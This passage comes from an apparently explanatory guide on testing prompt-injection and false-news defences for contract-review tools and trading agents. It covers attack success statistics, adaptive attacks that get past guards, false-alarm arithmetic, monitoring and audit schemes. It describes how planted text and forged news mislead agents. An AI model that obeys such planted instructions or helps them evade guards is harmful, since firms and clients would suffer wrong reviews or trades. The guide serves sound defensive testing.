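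Small samples cause the same problem. One of Na and colleagues' attacks has a 100% success rate for Microsoft shares, but there were only three days on which it could have changed the decision to the one the attacker wanted. Even if those days were independent, three successes out of three are consistent with a true rate as low as 37%.

A firm also has to test each attack repeatedly, because a single attempt doesn't show the effect of persistence. When CAISI tried each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed. The rate reached only 80% because some attacks kept failing.

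### Attack success at a fixed false positive rate

Wang and Saxena propose a common protocol for testing trading agents' defences. The tester places the defence between the news feed and the agent, replays the same attacks, and counts how often the agent's decision still changes. The tester also runs the agent on harmless news and counts how often the defence wrongly interferes. Most defences have an adjustable threshold, so the tester repeats both measurements at many settings and plots one against the other.

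Suppose filter A lets 30% of attacks succeed and blocks 1% of genuine news, while filter B lets 10% succeed and blocks 20%. These figures don't show which filter is better. If a firm relaxes B's threshold until B also blocks only 1% of genuine news, B might let 45% of attacks succeed. A is then the better filter for a firm that can't tolerate blocking more than 1% of genuine news.

The protocol compares each defence with two existing results. The agent without a defence changed its decision in 61.7% of attacked runs, with no false positives. The star layout, in which an aggregator summarises three analysts' reports for a trader, reduced this to 9.5%, with a false positive rate of about zero. Wang and Saxena write that a filter would materially improve on the star if it halved attack success while blocking no more than 5% of real news. This seems to be a mistake, because halving 61.7% leaves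 about 31%, which is worse than 9.5%, and the filter would also block more real news. Such a filter might still be useful to a firm that needs a faster decision than the star allows.

The star's false positive rate is also uncertain, because eight clean decisions without an error are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 31%. The protocol also measures false positives on the agent's ordinary feed. If that feed contains no true report of an arrest, a defence that blocks every such report will still show no false positives. A firm should therefore add true breaking news to the clean cases.

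Measuring attacks only by how often they change the agent's decision understates the benefit of capping order size, which is a promising defence. A cap can remove most of the possible loss, but the attack still counts as a success if the agent buys when it would otherwise have held. A firm that tests a cap should report the order size and the largest likely loss along with the attack success rate.

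### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates safety

Testing a tool against a list of known attacks takes little effort, and a tool that fails clearly needs work. Passing is much weaker evidence that the tool is secure, because a real attacker whose first attempt fails can try something else, including an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against attacks of this kind. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most had originally been reported to stop nearly every attack. Similarly, when CAISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best new one, written for that model, 81%. CAISI developed the new attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another, so the higher success rate was not just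 a result of tuning the attacks to the test tasks.

PIGuard, one of the guards that did poorly on contracts, reduced the success of a fixed attack to zero on every model in *AutoDojo* (2026). When the researchers generated new wordings, attacks worked again to some degree against most of the defences that had stopped the fixed one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a small Qwen model and found that adaptive attacks had success rates of up to 50% against a group of defences, including PIGuard, that had done well against fixed attacks. *PIArena* (2026) found that even when attacks were not adapted to the defence, defences that worked on one collection of tests often failed on others.

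Newer models now resist most of the attacks on fixed lists. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report that attacks people wrote for a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The researchers then used AI agents to search for new attacks in 100 simulated tasks. Every model they tested became significantly less resistant as the attacker became more capable, and the strongest attackers misled even the most robust models in some tasks.

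These results don't predict how often a finished product would fail. The planted instructions asked for harmless actions, which a model may be more likely to take than obviously malicious ones, and the researchers switched off the protections that Google places outside the Gemini models. The decline still shows that a model can resist a weak attacker and fail against a stronger one. Testers should therefore report how capable the attacker was and how much effort they spent on the test.

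An adaptive attack can also fail because the attacker was weak. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a way to train more resistant models, tried an automatic attacker that never received a useful signal about which attempts came closer to working. The researchers declined to count its failure as evidence of safety. A firm can check for this by running the same attacker against an unprotected copy of the tool. If the attacker can't mislead that copy either, the test provides little evidence about the defence.

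Checks outside the model have done better than defences that rely on the model itself. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from models protected in nine ways. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary application code, which inspected each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for order limits, which ordinary code can also enforce. It is less relevant to contract review, because a program can search an answer for a known secret but cannot easily tell whether the answer is wrong.

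Nearly all this research concerns planted instructions. An attacker could adapt a false news story in the same way, by trying different events and sources until the agent trades. Wang and Saxena wrote their 62 attack texts in advance and did not revise them in response to the agent's answers, so their protocol, like any fixed list, does not test the agent against an attacker who adapts. The list is still useful for comparing defences and for checking that an update has not brought back an old problem.

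A small law firm can't run thousands of automated attacks, but it can ask its vendor who has run them, on which version of the tool, and with what budget. It can also pay an outside tester to spend a few days trying to mislead the tool, and keep the texts that misled it for later tests.

### What a count of zero means

The smallest of the guards that Heimann and colleagues tested raised no false alarms on 683 private contracts. This does not mean that its true false positive rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the contracts are independent, the chance of no false alarms is (1 − p)⁶⁸³. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

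(1 − p)⁶⁸³ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0044, or 0.44%

Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation. A true rate of 0.44% would mean 44 false alarms in 10,000 clean contracts.

The calculation also assumes that the tested contracts resemble the firm's own. About 45% of the tested contracts were for software subscriptions, and an eighth were short enough for most guards to read in one piece. A firm that reviews long construction contracts could see more false alarms, because a guard has more chances to make a mistake in a long document.

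The same arithmetic applies to missed attacks. To show that fewer than 5% of attacks mislead its tool, a firm needs to test 59 attacked contracts without a failure. To show fewer than 1%, it needs 299. The attacks should also use many different wordings, because copying one text into 299 contracts mostly tests that text. A detector that caught nine randomly chosen wordings in every contract could still miss up to 28% of wordings.

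### How many alarms are real

Suppose one contract in 1,000 carries an attack, and a guard has 90% recall (it catches 90% of attacks) and a 5% false positive rate. Out of a million contracts, 1,000 carry an attack and the guard catches 900 of them. It also flags 5% of the 999,000 clean contracts, or 49,950. That is 55.5 false alarms for each real catch, and only 1.8% of all alarms are real. In general:

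false alarms per catch = f(1 − a) / (ra)

Here f is the false positive rate, a is the share of contracts attacked, and r is the recall. If a lawyer needs five minutes to dismiss each false alarm, the firm spends more than four and a half hours dismissing false alarms for every attack it catches.

Nobody knows what share of contracts carry an attack, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table assumes 90% recall throughout.

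| Share of contracts attacked | False alarms per catch, 5% false positive rate | False alarms per catch, 0.44% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 55.5 | 4.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 555.5 | 48.9 |

A firm can't tell a good guard from a bad one with a small test. If a guard raises no false alarms on 60 clean contracts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.9%. At that rate, if one contract in 1,000 carried an attack, the guard would raise about 54 false alarms for each attack it caught. To be confident of no more than one false alarm per catch at the same attack rate, a firm would need to test about 3,300 clean contracts without a false alarm. Few law firms have that many to spare, but a vendor may.

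### Monitoring and retesting

A test measures one version of a tool on one set of documents, so the firm should repeat its tests whenever the model, guard, instructions or data source changes. For example, the newer version of ProtectAI's guard flagged far more clean contracts than the older one. A vendor may change the model behind a service without renaming it, so the firm should require notice of changes in its contract with the vendor.

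A firm that adds a data source may need to write new tests as well as repeat the old ones. If a trading agent that read only company filings starts reading social media, far more people can write text that it will read. The firm then has to revise its description of the attacker and add test cases to match.

Between tests, the firm can watch for unusual results. Suppose a guard normally flags 1% of clean contracts and the firm checks 100 a week. Five or more alarms would occur by chance in fewer than one week in 250, so if that happens, the firm should find out whether the guard has changed, a new kind of contract has arrived or someone is attacking. The firm should also investigate if alarms suddenly stop for several months. It can also add a few known attacks to the incoming documents each month, provided that someone removes them before they reach a client or cause a trade.

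An investigation needs a record of what the tool read and did. In October 2026, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Its principles include a record that the agent cannot alter and a separation between what the agent is allowed to do and what it decides to try, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

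The firm also needs its own definition of an incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary US guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA on incidents with highly capable agents, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that this leaves out actions caused by prompt injection. A trade on false news probably falls outside the definition as well, because the owner told the agent to trade on news. A firm that adopted the definition unchanged would have no procedure for an agent that someone has manipulated.

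For recovery, the agencies recommend that an organisation verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work. A trading firm could do this by adding the text that misled the agent to its test set and restarting the agent only when the repaired system passes the tests.

### What established schemes test

A vendor may offer a certificate or audit report in place of test results. Some of these cover manipulated inputs, but others cover only how a company manages AI.

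NIST's taxonomy describes attacks and defences but does not include a test. Hamin and colleagues (2026) published a draft of the next edition on 9 November, with comments due by 18 December. NIST is also writing sets of security controls for AI systems. Its page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists planned sets for single agents and for groups of agents, but neither seems to be out yet. In a January 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026), CAISI was still asking the public how to measure and improve the security of agents.

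CAISI's hijacking experiments test manipulated inputs, but they used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks in office work, travel, messaging and banking. A good result would therefore be little evidence of how securely a tool handles contracts or share trading. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that evaluates models on data kept secret from developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Secrecy stops developers from training a model on the test questions, but the attacks on a secret list would still be fixed in advance.

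OWASP's lists are more practical for a small firm. OWASP publishes one list for language models and another for agents, which ranks the hijacking of an agent's goals first. The lists describe risks and suggest defences but don't set a pass mark, so a vendor that says it "follows OWASP" has not shown how often attacks on its tool succeed.

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI, assign responsibility, and review and improve its procedures. An auditor can certify that the organisation does these things. The standard sets no maximum attack success rate, so a certified company could still use a contract tool that gives wrong answers when someone plants a single sentence in a document.

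Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) helps firms test AI systems. Its Supercharged Sandbox provides computing power and data for early experiments, and its AI Live Testing service advises firms that are trying a system in real markets. Taking part does not mean the FCA has approved the product.

| Scheme | Main subject | Does it test manipulated inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy | Names for attacks and defences | No, but it describes them |
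| CAISI's hijacking experiments | Agents that read planted instructions | Yes, in simulated tasks |
| OWASP's lists | Common security risks | No, but they tell a tester what to try |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management processes | Only if the organisation chooses to |
| FCA test environments | A firm's own AI project | Only if the test plan includes them |
| Independent audit | Whatever the client and auditor agree | Depends on the agreement |

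An independent audit can be the best or the worst evidence in this table, because one auditor may just read the vendor's policies while another may spend a month trying to break the product. A buyer should ask what the audit covered, which version was tested, how many clean cases were included and whether the auditors could adapt their attacks. None of the schemes seems to include a standard test for false news or for scope claims in contracts, so a firm will have to write those tests itself.

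### An argument for a contract reviewer

Suppose a law firm wants to claim that, when a supplier plants text in a contract, its lawyers will miss one of five important clauses no more than 1% of the time. It might support the claim as follows:

- Software compares each page with the extracted text, and it found every test file that contained hidden text.
- A detector catches 90% of planted instructions in visible type.
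- The review model gives a wrong answer in 20% of the contracts whose planted text the detector misses.
- A lawyer who checks the answer notices half of these errors.

Multiplying the three rates for visible text gives 10% × 20% × 50% = 1%, which just meets the limit. The firm can get the first two rates by testing the software. The lawyer's 50% is the weakest part of the estimate because no published study has measured it. If lawyers trusted the tool and noticed nothing, the combined rate would be 2%, double the limit.

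The firm could measure how often its lawyers catch errors by adding altered contracts to a training exercise and counting the errors they find. But a lawyer who knows about the exercise will be unusually alert, so the result will probably be too optimistic. The firm should also keep separate counts of false reports that a clause is missing and wrong descriptions of a clause, because a lawyer can check a quotation much more easily than confirm that a clause is missing.

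Scope claims need a separate calculation because a detector that catches 90% of planted instructions may catch far fewer scope claims. If it caught only half of them and the other rates stayed the same, the lawyers would miss 5% of the clauses. The firm could then limit its claim about the tool to planted instructions, or have a lawyer read the five clauses in full in every contract.

### An argument for a trading agent

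An investment firm could claim that false news will not cost an account more than 1% of its value in a day. It might support this by saying that ordinary software limits the agent's trades based on unverified news to 10% of the account, that the agent cannot borrow or sell short, and that the shares it trades rarely rise or fall more than 10% in a day. If those shares fell 10%, the account would lose 1% of its value.

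Much of this is easy to test. The firm can bypass the model, send oversized orders to the software that enforces the limit, and confirm that the software rejects them. It can also send many small orders to check that the limit applies to their total. The wording of a news story cannot change the result, because the software does not take news as input.

The argument is weakest where the software decides which trades depend on unverified news. If the software wrongly treats a forged report as verified, the limit on unverified-news trades doesn't apply and the agent could commit most of the account. The firm can avoid this by limiting all the agent's trades, but it would then profit less when the news is true.

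The assumption about prices can also be wrong. Emulex lost more than half its value within minutes, and a 50% loss on 10% of the account would be a 5% loss for the whole account. The firm could exclude small companies, whose prices move more, or set a lower limit for them. It also has to decide what to do about shares already in the account, because a false report might make the agent sell a large holding just before the price recovers.

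A sound argument for one account would not be enough for a broker with many customers whose agents read the same post. The broker would need a separate claim about the customers' combined orders, which it could test by sending the same false report to many simulated accounts at once.
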